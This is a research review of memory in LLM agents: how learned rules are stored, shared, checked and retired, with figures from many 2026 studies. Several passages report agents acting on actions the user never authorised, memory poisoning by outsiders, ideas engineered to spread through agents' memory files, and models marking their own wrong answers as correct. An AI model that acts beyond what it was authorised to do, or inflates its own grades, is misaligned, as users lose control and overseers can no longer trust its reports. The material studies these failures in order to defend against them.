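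Deletion by history removes a record once the agent has retrieved it at least five times, if the tasks it was retrieved for went badly on average. This helped all three agents when those tasks were judged with the strict check. With the lenient check, it hurt two of them, because the model's misjudgements led to good records being deleted too. Deleting rarely used records was safer, and it cut the health-records agent's strictly checked memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its success rate.

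Many of the records that deletion by history removed had a different fault. Their tasks closely resembled new ones, but the agent's output on the new tasks did not resemble the recorded output, so the records gave it little guidance. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. In the 2026 version, they add that a record can seem correct and still mislead as an example. If the robot once left two eggs on the counter to warm up for a cake, the record of that is accurate but a poor guide to unpacking a full box.

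### Rules built on other rules

A wrong rule can also become part of a new one. Suppose a Soar robot wrongly concludes in a substate that eggs go in the fridge. The top shelf is full, so it decides to move the butter to the freezer, and chunking compiles the reasoning into a rule:

IF the robot is holding eggs, AND the top shelf of the fridge is full, THEN move something from that shelf to the freezer.

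Chunking traces the decision back to facts in the superstate, so the new rule includes the eggs and the shelf but not the egg rule that connected them. If someone later deletes the egg rule, the robot will still clear the shelf for eggs that it no longer puts there. Any condition missing from the egg rule is also missing from the new rule, so the robot may move the butter when it is holding chocolate eggs.

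Program libraries such as Voyager's have a similar weakness, because a new program that calls an old one also runs the old one's bugs. But repairing the old program fixes both, unless the new one contains a copy of the old code instead of calling it.

An agent can apply a rule to many tasks unlike the ones it came from. *EvoBelief* (2026) tests an agent that checks its rules by experiment in simulated households. Over 80% of the decisions the agent made under a validated rule were in a different family of tasks from the one where it had validated the rule. This reuse helped the agent succeed more often with fewer model calls, but a wrong rule that passed validation by chance could spread just as widely.

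An agent can reduce the risk by not counting the episodes that produced a rule as evidence for it. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), an agent can use a new lesson at its next step, but the lesson becomes permanent only if other episodes support it. Each episode can count at most once for or against a lesson, and an unclear result counts as neither. With this method, Monday's eggs could not confirm Monday's lesson, and Wednesday's eggs could confirm it only if something indicated that the fridge was the right place.

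### How a guess becomes a fact

Rewriting a lesson can remove its source as well as its conditions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a memory that reads "The user lives in Seattle." The user may have said this, or someone else may have reported it. Only the user's own statement would justify changing the address in their profile, but the stored sentence is the same either way. The paper calls this loss of the source's limits "authority collapse."

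The study used 350 pairs of conversations built from customer-service tasks. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came from a tool or was the assistant's suggestion, and the user never accepted it. Seven models summarised the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unaccepted claim became a fact about the user, a decision or a standing instruction. The remaining combination avoided this only by keeping none of the 350 unaccepted claims. On average, the summaries left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and presented 17.8% with more authority than their source justified. About two thirds of the claims the summaries kept had gained authority.

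When the models were required only to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unaccepted claims gained authority. Clearer instructions, which also required the models to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, reduced this to 9.9%.

The researchers then tested whether agents would act on these memories, for example by changing a booking. When the source was removed, agents carried out 50.3% of the actions the user had not authorised and 49.4% of those the user had authorised, so they could not tell the two apart. The table shows how these rates changed with different kinds of information.

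| What the agent saw | Unauthorised actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a separate label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The warning made agents less willing to act on any memory, right or wrong. The label let them distinguish between memories, but the researchers supplied the correct labels in this test. When a model assigned the labels in a test of the whole process, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to none, and authorised actions barely changed, from 139 to 140. The 16.9% rate without labels is a better guide to practice than the 50.3% in the first test, where the researchers had removed the sources themselves.

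These tests measure permission rather than truth, so an unaccepted claim may well be correct. But an answer from a language model can gain authority in the same way. The egg robot gets the answer from its model that people usually keep eggs in the fridge, and a summary may turn this into "This family keeps its eggs in the fridge." If someone later mentions the bowl on the counter, the robot has to choose between what look like two statements about the family, although one began as a guess about households in general.

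### When several agents share a memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a false claim enters a shared store. Six agents read different sources over six rounds and proposed claims for the store. Another agent then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran the test with Claude Opus 5 and three smaller open models.

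When the store contained one false claim on the subject and no true one, the last agent had nothing to check the claim against and repeated it in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. When the store was empty, the agent always declined to answer.

The agent did much better when a true claim accompanied the false one. It then gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases, though this rose to 42% when three or more false claims accompanied one true one. Sometimes it gave both answers. Counting those cases too, it mentioned the false answer 60% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B and 16% of the time with Claude Opus 5. All these cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

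The researchers also compared rules for deciding what to admit to the store. The ranges cover the four models.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% |
| A model's judgement | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| At least two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Only trusted types of source | 12–16% | 13–48% |

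A rule requiring two independent sources blocked most false claims, but it blocked an even larger share of true ones. The rule also depended on recognising copies. It blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but when one source reworded another, the last agent gave the false answer in 68% of cases. Two independent sources can also both be wrong, so the software admitted 95% of the false claims that had independent support, even when the researchers told it exactly which sources were copies.

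Trusting only certain types of source worked best overall, with the last agent giving a false answer in 6–9% of cases. But this rule produced no correct answers in scenarios where the needed information did not come from a trusted type of source.

Mem0's software, which the researchers also tried, merged many repeated claims but did not consistently reduce false answers. It removed duplicates, not errors.

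In one test, repetition between agents had little effect on the number of false claims stored. The researchers stopped the six agents from reading the store, so they couldn't repeat one another's claims. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the number of false claims stored only fell from 28 to 27. With Qwen3.5-9B, the number of false claims stored stayed at 33. The false claims came from the original sources, and the agents mostly added agreement to them. The store admitted every claim, so the test doesn't show whether that agreement would help false claims pass a rule that counts supporters.

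Agents can also adopt false beliefs through discussion. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to shared false memories of checkable facts, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects. In *EquiMem* (2026), Meng, Narvekar and colleagues warn that one corrupted entry in a shared memory can affect later reasoning and that debate between agents does not filter it out.

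Outsiders can plant false records in an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* cites a 2024 study by Men and colleagues in which such records spread more easily through shared memories than through separate ones.

### Inherited notes and copied skills

An agent can also pass on its habits without sharing a live store. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had one agent produce answers under an evaluator that preferred long ones, then gave its records to a second agent. With an older DeepSeek chat model, the second agent's answers also shifted. The shift was 13.18 on Liu's scale, where 0 means no effect, and summarising the records reduced it to 2.03. But DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect, and a preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The main comparison between models used only six test tasks.

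A sentence in the later paper *Always-On Agents* summarizes this result by saying that such bias spreads to future agents with no safe level of contamination, but it does not mention that newer models were unaffected.

Notes can also carry ideas between agents that never share a context window. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas to spread and tracked them through agents' messages and memory files. Some ideas survived after the researchers wiped the agents' contexts, because the agents read them again from their files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the strongest models were generally more resistant. A brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Because they optimised the ideas to spread, their results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary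 mistake would spread this way.

None of these experiments tested copied skill libraries. Copying would probably cause problems because a copy contains the programs but not the failures, corrections and original conditions that would help the new owner decide which programs to re-check. The copy also misses later repairs to the original. Zhou and colleagues refer to a companion paper on making shared memory more robust, *More Verifiers Are Not Always Better*, which they listed as under review in October 2026. All the results above come from staged experiments, so they cannot show how often errors spread between agents in everyday use.

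### Spreading corrections

A shared store can spread a correction as quickly as an error. Suppose 20 robots share an egg rule that fails one time in ten, and each uses it once a week. A single robot would wait ten weeks on average for its first failure. Among 20 robots, the chance of at least one failure in the first week is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. One correction to the store then fixes the rule for all of them, whereas separate copies would each have to be corrected.

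However, correcting a rule quickly matters more when it is shared. If the correction takes four weeks, a single robot makes 0.4 more mistakes on average, while the group makes 8 more. Late corrections can also make beliefs swing back and forth in a group of agents that influence one another, as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* found in experiments with five open models. The swings disappeared when the agents answered factual questions that could be checked against evidence.

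A correction also has to replace the old entry for every agent that uses it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a service that records each entry's source and who may read it, and marks outdated entries as inactive. The paper tests whether MemClaw marks contradicted entries as inactive and how long a new fact takes to reach the agents allowed to see it.

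An agent that stores fewer doubtful lessons has fewer to correct later. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) takes at most one lesson from an agent's work on a task, and only if the agent made an identifiable decision, an observed result connects that decision to progress or to avoiding an error, and the lesson is still useful without the names and values of the original task. Agreeing with another agent is not enough, so with this system the robot could not turn a second robot's agreement about the fridge into a new lesson.

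## How can an agent tell from results that a rule has gone bad?

Some of an agent's rules will go bad however carefully it chooses what to store, and often the only sign is that they fail more than they used to. A good rule also fails now and then, so the agent has to decide how many failures are too many. That limit has to be high enough that the agent doesn't throw away good rules, but low enough that it doesn't keep acting on bad ones for too long.

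Zhou and colleagues, whose break-even condition sets how reliable a stored item must be, treat deciding whether a rule has gone bad as a statistical test. They show that the vote counts in ExpeL and ACE are badly tuned tests of the same kind.

### How ExpeL and ACE count votes

ExpeL starts each insight at 2 points, adds or subtracts 1 with each vote, and deletes the insight when it reaches 0. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 cast the votes because it used these operations more reliably than GPT-3.5 and made things up less. ACE keeps helpful and harmful counts for each entry, with no upper limit. Its public code flags an entry when the harmful count is above zero and at least as high as the helpful count.

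Zhou and colleagues applied both rules to stored answers. They cast one vote each time a verifier checked a use of an answer, and they treated answers flagged by ACE as retired. In the original systems, a language model decides the votes, so the experiments below test the counting rules under better conditions than the complete systems have.

### Why a vote count is a change detector

An agent can give each rule a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 after a failure, and falls by 1 after a success, but never goes below 0. The agent retires the rule when the score reaches a threshold. This is a version of the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. People use it in quality control to detect when a process starts to produce more defects. A memory system works the same way if it raises an item's confidence after each success, up to a maximum, and lowers it after each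 failure.

Suppose a rule's failure rate rises from 5% to 25% because some of the facts behind it have changed. The score's average change per use goes from 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The score still drifts towards zero, the healthiest value, so it can reach the threshold only through an unusual run of failures.

With a threshold of 4, the agent takes 232 uses on average to detect a bad rule, and it wrongly retires a healthy one about once in 150,000 uses. With a threshold of 5, it wrongly retires a healthy rule about once in 3 million uses, but detection takes 716 uses. Each further increase of 1 in the threshold makes wrongful retirement about 19 times rarer and detection about three times slower.

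Equal votes are the best choice only when a rule's failure rate goes from 5% to 95%, so that the stale rule is wrong as often as it used to be right. They can also detect smaller changes reasonably quickly if the stale rule fails more than half the time, because the score then drifts upwards.

A further problem with ExpeL and ACE is that their counts have no cap, so successes pile up. An ExpeL insight with 90 successes has 92 points. If its failure rate then rises to 25%, it still gains half a point per use on average. Even if the failure rate rises while the insight has only its original 2 points, the chance that ExpeL never deletes it is 1 − (0.25/0.75)², or 89%. For ACE, the chance is at least 50%. If a stale rule fails more than half the time, its count falls, but the failures must first cancel out the points it gained before the change.

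One stored item in the experiments answered questions about which Academy Awards a film's producer had been nominated for. It passed all 90 checks before the researchers changed the producers of some films, for example making Eminem the producer of *Goodfellas*. Over the rest of the run, it failed 93 of 333 checks, but its ExpeL score rose from 92 to 239. By the end of the run, it had given 894 stale answers.

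### How much should a failure count?

The best weights depend on how much more likely each result is if the rule has gone stale. A failure is five times as likely at a failure rate of 25% as at 5%, while a success is only slightly less likely. The likelihood-ratio test adds the logarithms of these ratios:

- Failure: ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ +1.61
- Success: ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ −0.24

A failure therefore weighs about as much as seven successes. If each failure adds 7 to a rule's score and each success subtracts 1, a healthy rule's score falls by an average of 0.6 per use (0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6), while a stale rule's rises by 1 (0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1). With about as many wrongful retirements as before, detecting a stale rule takes 41 uses instead of 232, or 54 instead of 716.

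The figure of seven applies only to this case. If a program has never failed, a single failure is strong evidence that something has changed. If a rule used to fail 20% of the time and now fails 90% of the time, a failure should count slightly less as evidence that the rule is stale than a success counts as evidence that it still works, because a stale rule would hardly ever succeed. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate each item's normal failure rate from its own record and weight its failures accordingly. For the Academy Awards item, a detector of this kind needed 19 checks, and the item gave 47 stale answers before it was retired.

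### Trying an item before trusting it

Detecting bad rules is more useful if the agent starts with good ones. Zhou and colleagues put each new rule through a trial. The agent answers by live reasoning as usual and also works out what answer the stored rule would have given. A verifier checks both answers on a random sample of questions. The trial saves no work, because the agent still does all the live reasoning.

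Each check gives the item a score:

U = steps saved + L × (1 if only the stored answer is right, −1 if only the live answer is right, 0 otherwise)

L is the loss from an error, measured in steps. The method turns these scores into a series of bets. Each item starts with an imaginary capital of 1, and at each check the method bets part of it that the item is more useful than live reasoning. The agent trusts the item once the capital reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad item. With δ at 5%, the target is 20. If the item is no better than live reasoning, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

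One item in the experiments answered questions about who lives in the same state as a given university. Each error wasted about 67 steps. In the item's trial of 33 checks, both answers were right 26 times, scoring 2 each time, and only the stored answer was right 7 times, scoring about 70 each time. The method divides each score by a fixed maximum, here about 74. If it always staked half the capital, a score of 2 would multiply the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 2/74 ≈ 1.0135, and a score of 70 would multiply it by about 1.47. The capital would end at 1.0135²⁶ × 1.47⁷, or about 21. The actual method averages over seven stake sizes and reached about 31.

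The agent then used the item almost 3,000 times without an error. After an edit to the facts, the item's reliability fell from 100% to 37%. The next four checks were a failure, a success and two failures. Each failure added 2.995 to the item's stale-rule score and each success subtracted 0.333, so the score after each check was 2.99, 2.66, 5.66 and 8.65, with the last above the threshold of 7. By then the item had given 29 stale answers. Under the ExpeL and ACE rules, it stayed in use until the end of the run and gave 2,427 stale answers.

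An agent that compares both answers to the same question doesn't need to know how accurate its live reasoning is. Estimating that accuracy first is risky. In one calculation, an agent aimed for a 5% chance of trusting an item at the break-even point, but the chance was 34% when it estimated its accuracy from 20 live answers and still 8% with 1,000.

The agent restarts any trial in progress when it learns that the relevant facts or its live reasoning have changed, since the earlier checks no longer count as evidence. The method makes each new trial for the same type of question stricter, because repeated trials give a bad item more chances to pass by luck. If the total allowed risk of passing a bad item is 5%, the first trial is allowed about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%.

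### Why rare questions may never earn trust

A trial needs a certain number of checks, and for a rare type of question the facts may change before the agent has collected them. Zhou and colleagues combine the relevant factors in a number called the certification load:

Θ = (rate of change × ln(1/δ)) / (audit rate × information per check)

The audit rate is the share of uses that the verifier checks. The information per check measures how well one result separates a good item from a bad one.

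Suppose a good item is right 95% of the time and a bad one 75% of the time. The information per check is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.144. With δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the agent needs roughly 3/0.144 ≈ 21 checks. If the verifier checks one use in ten, the agent needs about 208 uses to get that many checks. If the facts behind each type of question change once per 10,000 queries on average, Θ is about 0.021.

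For a type that makes up a share π of all queries, stored answers can safely handle a share of about e^(−Θ/π).

| Share of all queries | Queries before the item earns trust | Share that stored answers can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,080 | 81% |
| 1% | 20,800 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 208,000 | Almost none |

Lowering the risk limit δ from 5% to 1% raises the load by only about half, whereas checking half as many uses doubles it.

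Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and for small δ, no method that judges each item only by its own checked results can do better than this limit. An agent might do better by using evidence from related items, which their proof does not cover. For example, if a shop's website changes its checkout page, the agent could suspect all its stored items for that site.

With a simpler version of the trial, an item for a rare question about colleges and record labels needed 39 checks but had received only 8 when an edit made it unreliable. Across 30 runs, the 200 least popular types of question averaged about 7 to 15 checks each per run, and no item for any of them earned trust.

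### KQA-STREAM: stored answers while facts change

In the main test, KQA-STREAM, agents stored either answers or paths of links through a knowledge base while the facts changed. The test has 300 types of question, with 60 questions of each type. In each run, the agent received 200,000 queries, and some types were far more common than others. The researchers applied up to 24 sets of edits during a run. They used three sequences of edits and ten random orders of queries, and the verifier checked 10% of the uses of stored answers or paths.

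The live agent chose one link per model call. Each stored item was a table of answers that software had made by following a path known to be right, and the agent needed one call to match a question to the table. In the results below, a stale answer is one that was right when the agent saved it but is now wrong. The stale counts are per 10,000 queries, from runs in which nobody told the agent about edits. The last column gives the accuracy of the recommended version of the trial method, which did receive notices of edits.

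| Model | Stale, ExpeL rule | Stale, ACE rule | Stale, trial method | Accuracy, live reasoning | Accuracy, trial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 | 37.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 | 22.6% | 55.6% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 | 15.2% | 43.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 | 7.6% | 28.0% |

The vote counts produced 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the trial method, partly because they relied on items immediately and for more of the queries. A comparison of detection alone used 156 items that had gone stale, with the same checks for every rule. At the end of the run, 50% of these items were still in use under the ExpeL rule, 47% under the ACE rule and 2% under the likelihood-ratio rule. The average delay, counting at most 10,000 uses per item, was 4,069 uses for ExpeL, 3,949 for ACE and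 67 for the likelihood ratio. This comparison favored the vote counts, because they started without credit from the trial.

With Qwen3-8B, the trial method raised accuracy from 37.9% to 64.8% and used 21% fewer model calls than live reasoning. Most of the accuracy gain came from reusing paths known to be right. The vote counts reached 61.3% and 61.8% with fewer calls than the trial method. Zhou and colleagues think the accuracy gain is specific to this benchmark and expect the results on stale answers to carry over better. The trial method did not save calls on every model; Mistral-7B used slightly more than with live reasoning, and OLMo-3-7B used 12% more.

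In 5,779 periods between changes, an item no better than live reasoning was on trial, and the method never trusted such an item. This count leaves out mistakes in matching questions to tables. About 10% of the answers from trusted items were still wrong. The limit δ controls the risk of trusting an item that is worse than live reasoning, not how often a trusted item makes mistakes.

### Programs that had never failed

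In the coding experiment, the verifier compared each stored program's output with that of a reference program on inputs the agent had not seen when it wrote the code. The vote counts led to 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as the trial method, depending on the model. The ExpeL rule averaged 518 stale answers per 10,000 queries, the ACE rule 510 and the trial method 10.

The gap was larger than on KQA-STREAM because 86% of the programs that went stale had a perfect record before the change. A single failure of such a program is strong evidence that it has gone stale, but other healthy programs failed occasionally. A rule that used the same weights and threshold for every program had to tolerate those occasional failures, and the best one required about 78 failures before retiring a program. Among previously perfect programs that each rule eventually retired, the median delay was 874 uses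 for this rule and 30 uses, or about three checks, for the likelihood-ratio rule, which used each program's own record.

The trial method beat live reasoning by an average of 8.7 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between models. Mistral-7B gained 21.0 points, Qwen3-8B 3.1 and Qwen3-4B 2.4. With the vote counts, both Qwen models did slightly worse than with live reasoning. A strong model may have little to gain from stored programs. Trials also become slower when the live answer is usually right, because a check gives no evidence either way if the stored program and live reasoning are both right and use the same number of calls. This happened in about 85% of checks when the researchers measured efficiency by model calls, and the share of queries that stored programs could answer fell from 61% to 32%.

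### When caution costs accuracy

Zhou and colleagues used Wikidata, a knowledge base, to find real changes to public facts between 1992 and 2016. The changes were small, so most stale items were still right about most questions. The table shows averages for four models.

| Method | Accuracy | Stale answers per 10,000 queries | Model calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reasoning only | 17.5% | 0 | 4.47 |
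| Trust at once, never retire | 34.0% | 231 | 2.60 |
| ExpeL rule | 39.1% | 241 | 3.39 |
| ACE rule | 39.1% | 238 | 3.52 |
| Trial method, restarting trials after edits | 35.6% | 81 | 4.03 |
| The same, also discarding trusted items after edits | 33.7% | 0 | 4.22 |

The vote counts gave about three times as many stale answers as the fifth method but were 3.5 points more accurate. Live reasoning was wrong more than 80% of the time, so using an imperfect item immediately was usually better than reasoning live during a long trial. Discarding an item because 3% of its answers had changed also removed the unchanged 97%. The version in the last row, which Zhou and colleagues generally recommend, was no more accurate here than trusting everything forever and used 62% more calls.

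Counting votes can therefore be the better choice if an outdated answer does no more harm than any other error, but not if repeating an outdated answer is dangerous.

### Notices of change and other conditions

All five models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show how much today's strongest models would gain. Most of the edits were artificial, and the verifier always had the right answer. The researchers say more work is needed on text lessons, because it is harder to check whether advice was right.

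The strictest guarantee also requires notices of every relevant change. Without them, an item can pass most of its trial before a change and the rest after it. Incomplete notices still help. When the agent relied only on notices and missed half of them, it gave 325 stale answers per 10,000 queries. Adding the likelihood-ratio detector cut this to 28. When the agent received no notices, it gave 810 stale answers without the detector and 66 with it.

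A stored item can also lose its value because live reasoning improves. Suppose an item is right 90% of the time and saves two steps, and an error adds 50 steps. If live reasoning is right 80% of the time, the item saves a net 2 + 50 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 7 steps per use. If the provider then installs a model that is right 95% of the time, the net saving falls to 2 + 50 × (0.9 − 0.95) = −0.5 steps. The item fails as often as before, so a detector that tracks only those failures will miss the change. To detect it, the agent has to compare the item with live reasoning again.

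### When a language model is the verifier

Most agents have no answer key, so they rely on a model's judgement. Zhou and colleagues simulated a less reliable verifier by reversing some of its verdicts at random. With 5% of verdicts reversed, an item needed 1.9 times as many checks to become trusted, and average accuracy across the five models fell from 43.6% to 37.0%. With 20% reversed, it needed 3.7 times as many, and accuracy fell to 28.6%. The number of bad items that became trusted did not rise, but fewer items became trusted overall, and the method sometimes built new ones from wrong answers. Adjusting the method for the verifier's noise level did not help.

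Real judges can have error rates in this range. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B judges which skills and programs an agent should keep for spatial reasoning tasks. Its verdicts matched people's in 85.3% of the cases they examined, and it accepted 8% of the unsupported uses of stored items. When it judged a case again, it gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time. *EvoSpatial* presents this consistency as a strength, but it also means that asking the same judge again would correct few of its mistakes.

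A verifier's repeated errors are a bigger problem than its random ones. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers and a random 41% of wrong ones. If a rule's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the reported rate rises from about 3% to 15%. A well-tuned detector can still pick this up, though it needs nearly twice as many checks as it would with a perfect verifier. But if the rule and the verifier both rely on the same outdated fact, the verifier accepts every stale answer, so the reported failure rate doesn't rise and more checks won't reveal the change.

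*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own mistakes. The models answered factual questions and then graded their answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The grading differed somewhat between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Zhu and Simmons's kitchen agent could make the same kind of error because it rewarded itself whenever it declared a task done.

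The researchers then looked for a verifier that could correct the grades in a memory of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had marked 144 of them as correct, but only 15 of those were right. All figures in the table are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. A useful verifier needs a high figure in the second column and a low one in the third. Before any correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

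| Verifier | Verdicts and the truth | Verifier's errors and the original errors | Grades and the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
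| Checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models matched the truth better than the smallest one, but they also tended to make the same mistakes as Claude, and combining their votes did not remove these shared errors. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Rescaling the original grades could not help, because a right answer and a wrong one with the same grade would still have equal grades afterwards.

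The checker that looked up evidence did far better. Looking up a fact is close to having an answer key, so it would probably help less with advice or plans, where there may be nothing to look up. The questions were also unusually hard for these models, so judges may do better on easier ones.

### Evidence from running the answer

An agent's own grades for its past attempts are a more widely available source of evidence. Asadolahi and colleagues tested them on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, their agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts and the grades it had given them. The agent approved 90% of its right queries but also 76% of its wrong ones.

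When none of the four records it read was misleading, the agent was wrong 32% of the time. If it stored its work at that error rate, wrong queries would make up 0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90), or 28%, of the records it trusted. But reading wrong records led to more mistakes, raising the error rate to 61% when all four were wrong records that it trusted. With this effect included, the formula predicts that 45% of the trusted records will eventually be wrong, and the actual figure was 42%. Among questions of similar difficulty, the error rate also rose with the number of misleading records, so difficulty alone does not explain the increase.

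To correct the grades, the researchers used warning signs that require no answer key and no further model calls:

- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The result is empty although the question expects an answer.
- The query searches for a name that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old record.

When software found one of these signs, it marked the record as wrong but kept it in memory. About 90% of the marked records were wrong, compared with 46% of all records. The software missed many other wrong records, but marking can still help if enough of the marks are right. If marking a good record does as much harm as marking a bad one does good, more than half of the marks must be right. If it does twice as much harm, more than two thirds must be right.

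The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memory based on its own grades, and 56.9% with memory based on the corrected grades. Even with the mistakes the agent had approved, memory based on its own grades was better than no memory. Correcting the grades added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Other agents can look for similar signs. A coding agent can check whether a program compiles, and a research agent can check whether a cited page exists and supports the claim. The egg robot could check the next day whether someone had moved the eggs back to the counter. It would learn more from this than from asking its language model again whether eggs belong in the fridge, because the model would probably repeat the answer that produced the rule.

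## How can a bad rule be corrected or removed?

Suppose the egg robot notices that someone keeps moving the eggs back to the counter, so it deletes its fridge rule. The next box of eggs causes an impasse, so the robot asks its language model again, gets the same answer and probably stores the same rule. Deleting the fridge rule also doesn't remove the rule the robot built on it, about moving butter to make room for eggs.

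Other remedies avoid some of these problems, but each needs something the agent may not have.

| Remedy | What the agent needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Override the rule's decisions | A new rule that applies in the same situations | Other rules built on the old one stay in use |
| Find the mistake by trial | Attempts that do no harm, and a sign of success | The agent may blame the wrong feature |
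| Withdraw everything that rests on a failed fact | A record of what each item depends on | A missing link leaves a bad item in use |
| Let items expire | An estimate of how long they stay true | Facts do not change on schedule |
| Retire an item when a newer one contradicts it | A reliable way to match the two | Many conflicts are indirect |
| Re-check selected items | Access to the original source | The agent may check the wrong ones |

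### Correcting the decision instead of the rule

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, cannot delete the fridge rule. It adds rules but never changes existing ones, and it does not examine the rest of the agent's long-term memory. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) therefore proposed correcting the agent's decisions and leaving its stored rules alone. The egg robot could learn a second rule that rejects the fridge when the robot is holding eggs in this house. The old rule would still fire and prefer the fridge, but Soar would not select an operator that another rule had rejected.

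Laird demonstrated the method on control knowledge, the rules that choose between actions, and described extensions to other kinds of incorrect knowledge. The agent only has to work out which decision was wrong, not which of its many rules is at fault. But the correction covers only that decision, so the robot would stop putting eggs in the fridge but still move the butter to make room for them. The new rule also needs the right conditions, or the robot may start rejecting the fridge for milk.

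In *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, Hucka and colleagues, 1990), an agent with a camera and a robot arm used outside guidance to correct what it knew about moving real blocks. It again learned only by chunking.

### Finding the mistake by trying again

A later system, IMPROV, looked for the faulty knowledge behind a bad decision. Laird, Pearson and Huffman (1996), in *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, combined it with Instructo-Soar, which could learn from instruction but not repair its errors.

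In one example, a table holds a light, a red button and a green button. An instructor tells the agent to push the red button to turn on the light. The agent cannot explain why this would work, so it guesses that pushing the button causes the light to come on. It also assumes that the type of object matters but its colour does not, so it learns that pushing any button on the table turns on the light. Earlier versions of Instructo-Soar asked the instructor to confirm each such guess. With IMPROV, the agent could skip the question and rely on correcting itself later.

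When the agent pushes the green button, the light stays off and the agent has no rule for what to do next. IMPROV treats this as an error and tries other plans, starting with those most like plans that have worked before. When pushing the red button works, IMPROV compares that plan with the failed one. Both consist of pushing a button, so the conditions for that action must be wrong. But the buttons differ in position as well as colour, and IMPROV has to guess which difference matters. If it guesses position, the agent will fail again when someone rearranges the table.

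An instructor can spare the agent several failed attempts by helping at each stage. The instructor can say "Stop!" before the agent pushes the wrong button, "Push the red button" during the search, or "Think about color" during the comparison.

IMPROV assumes that a successful plan exists, and it may report an error when something unexpected happens, even if the agent's knowledge is correct. The researchers gave the combined agent only enough knowledge for simple examples like this one, to show that the combination could work. Trial and error is also less suitable for choosing medicines than for pressing buttons, because a wrong medicine can do harm. The agent can learn only what it can represent. The red button works because a wire connects it to the light, but this agent has no concept of wiring, so the best explanation it can find is that the button is red.

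### Recording what each conclusion rests on

An agent that has recorded the reasons for each conclusion can remove a mistake along with the conclusions that depend on it. Programs that do this are called truth maintenance systems. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes using recorded justifications to trace any belief back to its assumptions, and to update the affected beliefs when an assumption is withdrawn.

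The table applies the idea to the fridge rule. In June, the family gets hens, so statement A is no longer true.

| | Statement | Reason for it | After June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | This family buys its eggs from a supermarket | The family said so | Withdrawn |
| B | The supermarket sells its eggs chilled | The robot felt the box | Stands |
| C | Eggs that have been chilled should stay cold | The language model said so | Stands |
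| D | This family's eggs should stay cold | A, B and C | Loses its support |
| E | The fridge is the cold place in this kitchen | The robot checked | Stands |
| F | Eggs go in the fridge | D and E | Loses its support |
| G | If the top shelf is full, make room for eggs | F | Loses its support |

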